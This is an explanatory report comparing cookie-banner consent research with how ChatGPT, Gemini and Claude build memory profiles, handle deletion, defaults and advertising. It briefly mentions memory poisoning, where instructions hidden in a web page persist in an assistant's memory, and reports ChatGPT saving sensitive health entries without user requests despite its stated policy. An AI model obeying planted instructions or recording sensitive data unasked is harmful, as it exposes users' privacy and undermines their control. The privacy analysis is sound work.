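For each person and site, the extension picked one of six designs at random. The neutral one had three equal buttons, for settings, accepting and rejecting, in that order. With this design, people accepted all cookies in 65% of cases on the assigned sites and 61% in ordinary browsing. The other designs changed the answers in ordinary browsing as follows, in percentage points:

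| Design | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (share of answers) | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" only under settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" only under settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" on top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept" on top, other buttons grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject" on top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Changes of less than two points could be due to chance. Obstruction clearly had the largest effect. Greying out the other buttons had no further effect when "accept" was already on top.

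On the assigned sites, hiding the "reject" button cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives this figure and the 9.4 figure as percentages, but both are percentage points. Hiding the button removed about three quarters of refusals on the assigned sites and about two thirds in ordinary browsing.

The design that hid "reject" also put "accept" on top, and the economists separated the two effects in an appendix. In ordinary browsing, hiding "reject" by itself barely raised acceptance, but the share of people who closed the banner rose by 6 percentage points. Many people who couldn't refuse quickly were evidently unwilling to agree, so they closed the banner instead. Their privacy then depended on what the site does by default when a visitor makes no choice.

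### What people think closing a banner does

Closing the banner was the second most common response in ordinary browsing. On most American sites, this leaves the cookies on, but 52.2% of participants in the final survey believed that clicking the "X" refused them. Another 21.7% believed that it accepted them, and the rest were unsure.

In the EU, the majority would be right about the law but, as the audits found, often wrong about what sites do. Regulators also disagree about what closing a banner means. According to Farronato and colleagues, the Italian and Swedish authorities treat inaction as indecision, while the French and Luxembourg authorities treat it as refusal. Neither interpretation counts inaction as consent, but a site's operators might feel freer to ask again if the user is considered undecided.

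Many people are also wrong about what refusing does. Utz and colleagues asked 94 people what would happen if they clicked "decline". Twenty-eight expected to lose access to the site, 17 expected parts of it to stop working, and 12 thought the site would carry on as if they had accepted. These people had volunteered for a survey about banners, so they may not be typical. Still, when someone thinks refusing will lock them out, clicking "accept" may show only that they want to use the site.

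### What banners cost in time

In ordinary browsing, participants took an average of 7.34 seconds per banner with the neutral design and visited about 53 different sites a week. If each site showed one banner, they would spend 53 × 7.34 = 389 seconds, or about 6.5 minutes, on banners each week. At $36 an hour, roughly the average US wage, this time is worth about $3.90, which the economists round to $4.

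This is probably an upper estimate. It assumes that every site has a banner and asks again every week, although many sites remember the answer for months. The timing also started when the banner appeared, so it included any time people spent looking at something else. Utz and colleagues measured a median of 4 to 5 seconds for simple banners, which would reduce the total to about 4 minutes. But opening the settings took an extra 4 seconds, so making refusal harder takes up people's time as well as reducing the number who refuse.

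### Fatigue, habit or a sensible shortcut

"Consent fatigue" could be at least three processes. Fatigue in the strict sense means each request uses up some attention, so people would choose more carelessly at the fiftieth banner than at the first, and recover after a rest. Habituation means repetition has taught people an automatic response, which a rest wouldn't undo but an unfamiliar design might. Rational inattention means people judge, perhaps correctly, that reading the banner probably isn't worth their time.

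Farronato and colleagues tested fatigue directly. During the week of ordinary browsing, one group saw a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other at most once every 60. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited, and the second on 30%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted, refused or closed the banner. The estimates rule out differences of more than about 7 percentage points, so a smaller effect remains possible. Both groups had also seen about 20 banners in the opening session, so they may already have been fatigued when the week began.

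*Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that people in every group closed more banners as the week went on. The 2025 version still finds this, with an increase of about two points a day. When the economists compared each person only with themselves, the increase followed the number of sites visited more closely than the number of days, at 2.3 points for every ten sites. They think participants were probably losing interest in the study. This is plausible, but fatigue would produce the same pattern, and the experiment randomized only how often banners appeared.

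The evidence for habituation is stronger, though less direct. Nearly all of Graßl's participants agreed regardless of the banner's design, until the designs became unfamiliar. The French team chose its "Accept to be tracked" button partly to surprise people so they wouldn't click automatically, and it was among the most effective designs. In the German survey, 13 of the 61 people who had clicked said they did it out of habit.

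People's choices also show signs of rational inattention. When Farronato's team asked why people had accepted, 38.6% said they trusted the site, and 21.9% said it was easier. Participants accepted less often on political, government and adult sites, where they may have had more to lose, a distinction that someone acting purely from habit or exhaustion would not make.

None of these teams set out to separate the three processes, and all three may well affect the same person, but their remedies differ. Asking less often would reduce fatigue and, more slowly, habit. It would do little for people who see no point in reading, so an AI assistant that asks about memory only once could still get an answer the user hasn't thought about.

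### Comparing banners with a single choice in the browser

Farronato and colleagues also estimated which consent system would leave people best off. Their model assigns each person a value for accepting all cookies, refusing them, choosing particular types or closing the banner. Refusing counts as zero, and the other values can be positive or negative. The model subtracts value for having to open the settings. The value of closing the banner depends on what the person believes it does.

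The model then turns values into probabilities. The chance of choosing an option with value *u* is *e^u* divided by the sum of the same expression for all four options. The best fit to the data divides people into three types: "acceptors" (45%), "rejectors" (18%) and "discerners" (37%), who are moderately in favour of cookies and more willing to pick and choose.

For a discerner, accepting has a value of 1.21. The model predicts that, among discerners who either accept or refuse everything on a neutral banner, *e*^1.21 / (*e*^1.21 + 1), or 77%, will accept. Hiding "accept" under settings, which adds a click, lowers that value by 1.66 to −0.45 and the predicted share to 39%, even though the discerners' views about cookies are the same in both cases.

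The economists converted these values to dollars using the time it takes to open the settings. Four seconds on each of 53 sites comes to about 3.6 minutes a week, which they priced according to each participant's household income. The table shows the resulting benefit per person per week. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

| System | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
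|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden, closing accepts (typical US banner) | $2.03 | $2.69 | −$2.63 | $3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing refuses (EU norm) | $2.58 | $2.66 | $0.91 | $3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | $2.65 | $2.92 | −$0.12 | $3.63 |
| The same, and people know that closing accepts | $2.89 | $3.10 | $0.60 | $3.73 |
| Browser refuses everywhere for everyone | $4.98 | $4.76 | $5.03 | $5.24 |
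| Browser accepts everywhere for everyone | $5.81 | $6.94 | $0.37 | $7.01 |
| One personal choice in the browser | $6.63 | $6.94 | $5.03 | $7.01 |

Among the banners, an "accept" default leaves participants better off on average than a "refuse" default, because most participants seemed to want cookies and many of them closed the banner. But the difference is only 7 cents a week, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Acceptors gain 26 cents and discerners 35, while rejectors lose $1.03. Anyone who thinks that unwanted tracking is worse than missing out on personalisation would choose the "refuse" default, which EU law requires anyway.

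A single choice in the browser is worth $3.74 a week more than the best banner, and nearly all of that gain is saved time. Even a browser that refused all cookies for everyone would beat the best banner by about $2 a week, and people who accept cookies would gain from it too. The neutral banner with an "accept" default would match a personal browser setting only if people dealt with each banner in 0.64 seconds. Participants seem to agree with this ranking, since 62.4% preferred a tool that would answer all banners for them, while 13.4% preferred to decide site by site.

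These dollar figures rest on several debatable assumptions:

- The model takes people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. It corrects for mistaken beliefs about closing a banner, but not for mistaken beliefs about what companies do with the data.
- It leaves out the effects on other people. One person's data can help a company draw conclusions about someone else who refused.
- It assumes that everyone makes the browser choice, without dark patterns, and that sites respect it.
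- It values only the time banners take, not the annoyance they cause. Counting annoyance would strengthen the case against them.

The section on the model also reverses the survey result without explanation, giving 52% as the share of people who believe that closing a banner accepts cookies. The mistake is probably in that section, because the earlier version of the study put the share who believed that closing refuses cookies at 60%. If the calculation used the reversed figures, the comparison between defaults could change, although a 7-cent gap was not a firm basis for policy anyway. The advantage of the browser setting is large enough that such an error would not eliminate it.

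The sample limits how far the results apply to Europe. Americans see fewer banners, and these participants let researchers record their browsing for $7.50, so they may care less about privacy than most people. The "EU norm" in the table also assumes full compliance with the law, and many European sites fall short of that.

At the US Federal Trade Commission, the economist Ginger Zhe Jin (2026) discussed the paper and questioned whether preferences would stay the same if regulators banned manipulative designs. She also asked whether sites would get round a browser setting with fingerprinting or new pop-ups, since companies had reacted in similar ways when Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking. If sites did the same, people would lose some of the time the setting is supposed to save.

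### What an acceptance rate can tell us

Figures on consent to tracking vary widely, and both the advertising industry and its critics can find one that supports their position. Quantcast, one of the largest suppliers of banners, claimed that over 90% of a billion users had consented, according to Nouwens and colleagues. The campaign group noyb maintains that few users want tracking. Utz and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 300 people that is consistent with noyb's view, in which about 3% were willing to accept marketing cookies.

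Quantcast's figure is weak evidence of what people prefer, because pre-ticked boxes or a hidden "reject" button can produce high acceptance among people who don't want tracking. The 0.16% who accepted everything when the boxes were empty also doesn't prove that noyb is right, because accepting meant ticking several boxes, and hardly anyone makes that effort, whichever answer it is for.

Neutral designs should give a better estimate, but their results vary. Acceptance was 61% to 65% in Farronato's experiment, though an earlier version of the study reported 55% to 62%. According to Bielova and colleagues, about 72% of those who answered Utz's neutral two-button banner accepted. Farronato and colleagues put the rate for the French control banner at 83%. The samples and tasks differed, and in France people had to answer before they could continue. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile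 with the idea that almost everyone would refuse if refusing were easy.

Jin was surprised that the American rates were so high and wondered whether people were afraid of losing convenience. The survey answers about being locked out suggest that some were. The type of question also matters, because "Accept all" combines remembered settings, visitor statistics and targeted advertising in one answer, and people who want their settings remembered may put up with the advertising. Among the few participants in Farronato's study who chose particular types of cookies, 83% allowed those for preferences and functions, but only 7% allowed those for selecting and delivering adverts. This group is too small and unusual to represent everyone, but its answers show how noyb could be right about advertising even though most people accept all cookies.

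Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than any single rate. They show that people are more willing to accept cookies on sites they visit regularly, and that choices vary much more between people than between sites. Stated attitudes predict these choices weakly, since participants who said they valued privacy highly were only 7 percentage points more likely to refuse.

Experience doesn't correct people's choices much either because, as Jin points out, people who accept cookies don't find out what companies then do with the data. Fewer than 4% of Farronato's participants said they were unsure what cookies do, and most could name a benefit and a risk of sharing data. But nobody showed them what companies had inferred about them, so we can't know from the experiment whether they would have accepted those inferences.

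## How an assistant builds a profile from conversations

A company that tracks people with cookies has to guess what they are like from the pages they open. Someone who reads an article about back pain may have a bad back, or may be reading it for a parent. An assistant has to guess much less because people describe their lives to it.

### Three conversations with one user

Marta, an invented user, teaches at a primary school in Lisbon and has her assistant's memory switched on. In March she asks it for a cover letter, mentioning that she is moving to Porto in June and can't stand long letters. In April she asks which exercises are safe for her back, because it hurts if she sits for more than half an hour. In May she types "Plan a day in Porto for me to look at flats". Although she doesn't mention her back that day, the plan she gets has short walks between viewings, no long bus rides, and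 only buildings with a lift.

Each time Marta sends a message, the assistant's software combines the provider's instructions, any notes about her, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, called the context. The language model generates its reply from this text. In March there are no notes, so the context holds only the instructions and her request.

The system then has to select what to keep. In the simplest design, the model does this while answering. The provider's instructions describe a tool for saving notes and roughly what to save. When the model's output includes a call to that tool, the application stores the text. OpenAI named ChatGPT's tool "bio". According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's policy reserved it for information such as preferences, recurring tasks and facts the user had asked ChatGPT to keep. The policy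 excluded trivia, short-lived facts and sensitive data such as health, unless the user asked. No fixed rule determines that a house move is worth saving and a lunch order isn't, so the result depends on how the model applies this guidance to each message.

From the March conversation, the model might save "User is moving from Lisbon to Porto in June" and "User prefers short letters". In April, it should not save anything about Marta's back, but suppose it saves "User has back pain and cannot sit for more than 30 minutes".

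Other systems make the selection afterwards, when a background process reads many conversations and writes a summary, such as "Marta is a teacher who is moving to Porto in June, has back trouble and likes brief answers". Marta never said she likes brief answers. The process inferred it from her dislike of long letters. It must also reconcile old facts with new ones. In Loomba and Leong's example, a user moves from Delhi to Chicago. The system should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi, but it might be useful to remember that the user once lived there.

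In May, the application has to find the notes that bear on Marta's request. If there are only a few, it can insert them all. With hundreds, it can search by meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose Marta's request becomes (0.8, 0.5), the note about her back (0.9, 0.3) and the note about letters (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness, cosine similarity, multiplies two lists position by position, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

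- request and back: (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) / (0.943 × 0.949) = 0.97
- request and letters: (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.943 × 0.906) = 0.62

The application therefore fetches the note about Marta's back and places it in the context with her request. The model generates the plan from both. The conclusion that Marta needs a lift first appears in the plan. It is not in any list of memories, but the plan is now part of her chat history, so a later summary of that history could include it.

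Remembered details can also leave the conversation. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may use them to word a web search, for instance by adding someone's diet to a search for restaurants. Marta's plan might begin with a search for flats with a lift, which gives the search service a hint about her health even without her name. Loomba and Leong warn that memory can also store instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page, and that the system may keep applying them in later conversations.

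### Saved entries and recall without an entry

With saved memory, Marta can open the list, find the entry about her back and delete it. Chat-history recall may leave no such entry, because the application can draw directly on the April conversation when it prepares the answer in May. OpenAI notes that information derived from chat history also changes over time as ChatGPT updates its selection of what is useful.

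OpenAI gives users two partial views of this process. A memory summary shows the highlights but can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or taken from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A list called Sources, which appears under some answers, shows the chats, files or emails that contributed, though not necessarily all of them. Marta could read the whole summary, find nothing about her back and still get a plan that takes it into account. Some users dislike the change from a list to an overview. Deltarune objected to losing the entries that users control in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, and a reply assured them that the summary and saved memories serve different purposes.

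Providers can make recall more visible than this. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison compared Claude, Anthropic's assistant, with ChatGPT. Claude looked up earlier chats through tool calls that appeared on the screen, while ChatGPT automatically put details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one. Willison preferred the visible calls because they made it easier to anticipate how the context would affect an answer. Both companies have since changed their systems. In *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Anthropic still promises visible searches, with links to the chats that Claude used. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT looks for past context only when it is likely to improve the answer.

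Researchers can't audit an assistant's recall the way they audited cookie banners, because its memory is stored on the provider's servers. A user can notice that an answer contains something from an old conversation, but an outsider can't use a crawler to count how often that happens across thousands of accounts.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. OpenAI concedes in *Dreaming* that this version relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and that its entries went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and selects what to carry forward. At first it only supplemented the list. In early June 2026 OpenAI launched a version that can work without the list, initially for paying users in the United States, and planned to extend it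 to more countries and to free users over the following weeks. Some users can switch back to the old list.

The new process rewrites its notes as time passes. OpenAI's example is "You're going to Singapore in July", which becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. In another example, a user asks for help with the same trip and gets an itinerary based on a love of wildlife photography, an unusually strict need for air conditioning and a dislike of cramped seating when dining alone, none of which the request mentions. The itinerary is much more useful than the generic answer OpenAI prints beside it, and it shows how much detail a profile can hold after some ordinary travel planning.

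OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows their preferences and keeps up with changes over time. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These tests measure how well ChatGPT uses information about the user, but not whether it keeps information the user would rather it didn't.

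Google's assistant, Gemini, has two kinds of memory. Users can save facts or instructions, either in the settings or by asking during a chat, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Gemini can also generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights" from the chats in a user's activity log. The notice lists these insights and chat summaries among the data Google collects, so Google treats them as information about the user. Google also warns in the notice that Gemini may personalise answers with sensitive information from chats.

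During 2026 Google extended this memory to more people and more kinds of conversation. It renamed the feature from "Past Chats" to "Memory", and in April it announced the feature for British users in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. That month ConductAtlas (2026), an automated log of changes to companies' terms, recorded that Google had removed wording that limited personalisation from chat history to users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The log could have misread the change, but the British launch is consistent with it. Since June, spoken conversations with Gemini have also been able to use memories, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

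Gemini can build a user's profile from more than chats. Through its Personal Intelligence feature, Google lets users connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and their search history, and promises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". In March 2026, the feature was available only to paying adults in the United States. To include their photos, users had to turn on face grouping and tell Google which face was theirs.

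People can also import a profile from a competing assistant. Google's *Make the switch* describes a prompt that users paste into their old assistant to get a summary of their preferences, which they then paste into Gemini. They can also upload whole chat histories, up to 5 GB according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories*. If Marta's old assistant wrongly concluded in its summary that she likes brief answers, Gemini would start with the same mistake but without the conversation that led to it.

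Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March 2026. Claude then condensed a user's chats into a single summary, updated every 24 hours. Cornelißen (2026), in *Studie*, dates the next change to July, when Claude began to save separate topics during the conversation. In August, Anthropic extended this memory to Cowork, where Claude carries out longer office tasks (*Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). A user who has discussed a conference in chat can ask Cowork for the budget without repeating the headcount, the city or the speakers.

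Claude keeps each topic in a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. It leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and never saves things like criminal history or immigration status. If Claude follows these rules, its memory would contain nothing about Marta's back. Cornelißen points out that nobody has independently checked whether it follows them.

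The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* observes that saving during the conversation also removes the pause at the end of a chat, when a user might have decided the exchange wasn't worth keeping. Under the old system, Marta could have kept a conversation out of the next summary by deleting it in the evening.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

The best evidence of what an assistant keeps comes from Dash and colleagues, who studied data donated by 80 ChatGPT users. The participants had asked OpenAI for copies of their data, as the EU's GDPR entitles them to do. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, the paid-research website that Farronato's team also used for its cookie experiment. All said they used ChatGPT regularly and had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use. About 63% lived in Europe and 34% in the United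 States, and nearly three quarters were men.

The files include each use of ChatGPT's "bio" tool, along with the message just before it. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people, who had an average of about 32 each. The 1,058 conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 prompts, so within them ChatGPT saved an entry about once every 11 prompts.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detected request. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store", "add to memory" and "forget", and found them in 84 cases, or 4%. Cornelißen notes that the search misses requests phrased in other words. But even if it missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created about 80% of the entries without being asked. OpenAI's policy allowed this, since it let ChatGPT save whatever might be useful later.

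The researchers had the language model GPT-4o label each entry using the GDPR's definitions of personal data and special-category data. It labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data. Health was the most common sensitive subject, appearing in 61% of the special-category entries. Of the participants, 54% had at least one special-category entry, and 35% had at least one about health.

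The 28% figure is far too low as a legal measure, because each of these entries was about the holder of a particular account. "User likes Nirvana" is personal data if OpenAI can link it to an account holder it can identify. GPT-4o seems to have relied on more obvious markers, such as names, which it found in 41% of the entries it flagged.

The 7% matters more, because OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 144 entries, and the researchers detected only 84 requests to save anything. Even if all 84 had concerned sensitive subjects, about 60 sensitive entries would have had no detected request behind them. The true share could be well above or below 7%, however, because the labels came from GPT-4o. When two of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only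 74% of the time.

GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of entries, and its labels for this category matched the researchers' in 93% of cases. Some of these entries are intimate. One recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure in major career decisions. But the category covers any mention of what a person wants, intends, feels, believes, knows or perceives. Of the psychological entries, 73% contained a "desire", which includes simple preferences, while 14% contained an emotion. The 52% figure is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT recorded people's goals and tastes than that it compiled psychological assessments. Dash and colleagues think this reflects the assistant's purpose, since lasting goals are more useful in later conversations than passing moods.

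The study's most quoted figure, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said, measures word overlap. The researchers calculated what share of each entry's words also appeared in the user's text. The average was 84% when they compared entries with the user's current conversation and all earlier memories, and 47% when they used only the message that triggered the entry. Longer text produces more matches, partly by chance, and an entry can reuse a person's words and still get the meaning wrong.

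A better test in the same study had GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from the user's text. These were the results:

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Roughly a quarter of the entries went beyond restating what people had written, though usually not by much. When one person asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, ChatGPT saved that the user wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o rated that entry as logically inferred. Another person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which was rated as weakly supported. Some of the entries rated as unsupported may be accurate, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see. The researchers rated 50 entries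 themselves and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time.

Dash and colleagues then trained or prompted three openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, and ran them on messages that ChatGPT had not used. If ChatGPT had saved something from every message, the share of entries with sensitive content would have risen from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The team also built Attribution Shield, a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which leaves out who wants to quit. In a small test of about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions as revealing less about the user, and the researchers found the answers about as useful as answers to the originals in roughly nine cases out of ten. But users would lose some of the personalisation they turned memory on for.

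The study's 80 participants were paid volunteers who let strangers read their chats. They can't represent hundreds of millions of users, and they may have confided less in ChatGPT than other people do. The study also used GPT-4o, the model participants had originally talked to, to evaluate its own system's work. Most importantly, the study describes the list of saved memories, which OpenAI has since largely replaced with dreaming. The study could count 2,050 memories because that list stored them as separate entries. It did not measure chat-history recall, so participants' full profiles may have been larger even then.

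### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose Marta wants her assistant to forget about her back. The information may now be in the April chat, a saved memory, a summary and the plan for Porto, and deleting one of these does not necessarily delete the others. This is what each company describes:

| Assistant | If she deletes only the chat | If she deletes only the memory | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
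| ChatGPT | A saved memory made from it stays | The chat stays, and recall may use it again | Logs of deleted saved memories: up to 30 days |
| Gemini | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers | The chat stays | Chats: 18 months by default; chats that human reviewers have read: up to three years |
| Claude | The memory stays | The chat stays, and on paid plans Claude can search it | The same as for chats |

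OpenAI says that to remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, users should delete it from the saved memories and the memory summary, delete every chat and file that contains it, and disconnect any app that contains it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less often but deletes none of the sources. Turning memory off leaves the chats in place, and if a user turns it on again later, ChatGPT can create new memories from them. If a user turns off only the use of chat history, OpenAI schedules the information it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

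These terms are easy to misread. Rojas (2026) warns in the headline of *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that the memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes a chat, but a saved memory that outlives its chat has no expiry date. The 30 days apply to logs that OpenAI may keep after the user has deleted the memory itself.

Google's rule for chats is simpler, because deleting a chat also stops Gemini from using it for personalisation. But human reviewers read a small share of chats to improve or protect the service, and Google keeps those for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original. Facts and instructions that users have asked Gemini to save stay until users remove them. With Personal Intelligence, Marta would have to both delete the chats and disconnect the app. If she did only one, Gemini might find her physiotherapist's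 email again, or the chat in which it had already used that email. After someone deletes an email or photo from a connected app, Gemini's answers may not reflect the change for days.

Before a change in 2026, deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's summary within 24 hours. Now the topics stay in memory until the user deletes them individually or resets the whole memory. Pausing memory keeps everything for later. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory* advises people to delete a conversation if they don't want Claude to remember it. That worked under the old system, but deleting a conversation now leaves the memory in place.

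All three companies offer temporary or incognito chats that don't add to memory, though Google still stores temporary chats for 72 hours. Deleting information from past conversations removes only one company's copy, so if Marta has moved her profile from ChatGPT to Gemini, she has to delete it in both places. OpenAI may also use personal users' chats and remembered information to improve its models unless they turn that setting off, and removing information from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a list.

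### Advertising

As of October 2026, Google does not use Gemini chats to show people adverts, and it promises to tell users clearly if that changes. The promise covers the chats themselves. It does not alone determine how other Google services, such as Maps, use details that Gemini passes to them, because those services follow Google's general privacy policy. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show adverts in ChatGPT and began testing them with users in the United States in February. The same month, Anthropic said publicly that Claude would remain free of adverts.

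An assistant builds a profile of a user to improve its answers, but a provider that shows adverts could also use the profile to choose them. Dash and colleagues point out that advertising platforms can manage with broad interest categories, whereas ChatGPT's memories record individual goals and plans. An advertising company using a cookie might put Marta in a group of people interested in back pain. Her assistant's notes also record that she is moving house in June and can't sit for more than half an hour, which is enough to choose an advert for a standing desk and decide when to show it.

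## How users are asked about memory, compared with cookie banners

Claude and Gemini both start with memory on, so Marta could have received her plan for Porto without answering a question about memory. A website in the EU is supposed to ask before it stores an optional cookie. Assistants more often give people a switch in the settings, and sometimes a notice about it.

### What each assistant asks

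The companies' own pages describe these arrangements as of October 2026:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory at first | Depends on version and region | On | On for individuals, off for organisations |
| Prompt or notice | A notice when the 2026 version arrives | None mentioned at the UK launch | One, about sensitive topics |
| Way to the switch | Settings, Personalization, Memory | Settings, Personal context, Memory | Settings, Memory, then "Pause" or "Reset" |
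| Difference for Europe | Chat-history recall was off at first in 2025 | Memory arrived later, but on | None stated |

OpenAI has treated Europe differently from the start. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, saved memories reached paying users in April 2024 everywhere except Europe and Korea. Paying Europeans got chat-history recall on 8 May 2025, but it was off by default, so they had to find "Reference chat history" and turn it on. Free users followed on 3 June. Those in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein saw a prompt to enable recall, which stayed off if they ignored it. Elsewhere, free users who already had memory on got recall automatically.

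When OpenAI upgraded memory in 2025, people who had already opted out stayed opted out, according to an update to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Learn Prompting's *OpenAI's Memory Improvements for ChatGPT* describes a pop-up that came with the upgrade and led straight to the memory settings. For the version launched in June 2026, OpenAI promised users a notice inside ChatGPT when the update reached them, which informs them without asking for consent. The announcement mentions no separate default for Europe.

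Google kept Gemini's memory of past chats out of Europe until 2026, then introduced it switched on. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* dates the British launch to 29 April. Google told British users that the setting was on by default and they could turn it off at any time. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same default for Europe as a whole.

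But in its privacy notice for Gemini, Google lists Memory among the features for which it relies on consent under EU and UK law. ConductAtlas dates that wording to 30 April, the day after the launch. The two statements would be consistent if Gemini showed Europeans a consent screen before memory started working, but the British announcement doesn't mention one. The same notice also lists using past conversations to customise answers as an example of legitimate interests, so it is unclear whether Google thinks it has asked users for consent.

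Google was more cautious with Personal Intelligence, which draws on connected apps such as Gmail. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, the company excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the worldwide release of the trial version. This keeps Europeans' emails out of the profile without giving them a choice.

At first, Anthropic had Claude search old conversations only when users asked, and TechRadar welcomed this as an opt-in choice in *You can now give Claude access to memories of previous conversations*. By March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, Claude had one setting for searching old chats and another for generating memory from them, and both were on by default.

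Anthropic now turns memory on by default for individual users, both free and paid. On its Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to enable memory first, and Anthropic says it then stays off for each employee until that person turns it on. OpenAI likewise disables the new version of memory by default for healthcare customers and regulated businesses. Both companies are therefore more cautious with customers that have compliance departments than with private individuals, for whom memory is mostly on by default.

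Anthropic does ask individual users whether Claude may remember sensitive topics. The first time Claude leaves one out of memory, a notice in the chat lets the user turn the setting on. After that, another notice appears each time Claude saves something sensitive. If the user declines, Claude also removes any sensitive items it has already saved. Marta would be asked in April, with her bad back as the example.

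### What it takes to refuse, and what it costs

Users can accept memory in Claude or Gemini without clicking anything, but refusing it takes three or four clicks, counting from opening the settings. Paying Claude users must turn off a second switch to also stop Claude searching old chats. In ChatGPT, turning off saved memories also turns off chat-history recall, though OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

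The main drawback of refusing memory is having to explain everything again, but users also lose some features. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a yearly recap, works only with both of ChatGPT's older memory settings on. Computer History, an optional log of activity in a Mac's apps and websites that ChatGPT can consult, also requires memory. When OpenAI introduced project-only memory in August 2025, users had to turn on general memory before they could use it, even though project-only memory stops ChatGPT from carrying information between a project and other conversations.

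Claude users face a similar all-or-nothing choice. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* cites The Register's finding that no setting keeps chat and Cowork memories separate while memory is on. Someone who wants Claude to remember a holiday but not an office budget has to manage its memory topic by topic.

Refusing memory for a single conversation is much easier. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a choice between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before the first message. The personalised kind, which OpenAI added in August 2026, uses existing memories without creating new ones. Marta could use it to ask about her back and still get an answer that takes her job into account.

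### What users think memory is

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the method that brought Marta's notes into her May conversation.) The participants were 19 to 27 years old, and most had studied engineering, computing, design or science. The researchers asked how they thought memory worked, what they would share and what they would like to control, then sorted the answers into themes. They found four views of memory:

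- It lasts only as long as one conversation. Participants who believed this thought that nothing passed from one chat window to the next.
- It is a form of training. Some thought their chats went into the data from which the model itself learns, and one feared that this had happened from the very beginning.
- It is a process of selecting and summarising. One participant described a system that extracts the important points and puts them in a separate store, which is close to how saved memories work.
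- They didn't know. One participant wasn't sure that a memory function existed. Another, an AI researcher, had never used it.

The first view is the riskiest, because people who believe it may say more than they otherwise would. Some users start a new chat when the assistant gets stuck on a bad instruction, but if recall is on, the assistant can still draw on earlier chats. The second view is wrong about how memory works, but the worry behind it is reasonable, since OpenAI may use personal chats and memories to train its models unless the user objects.

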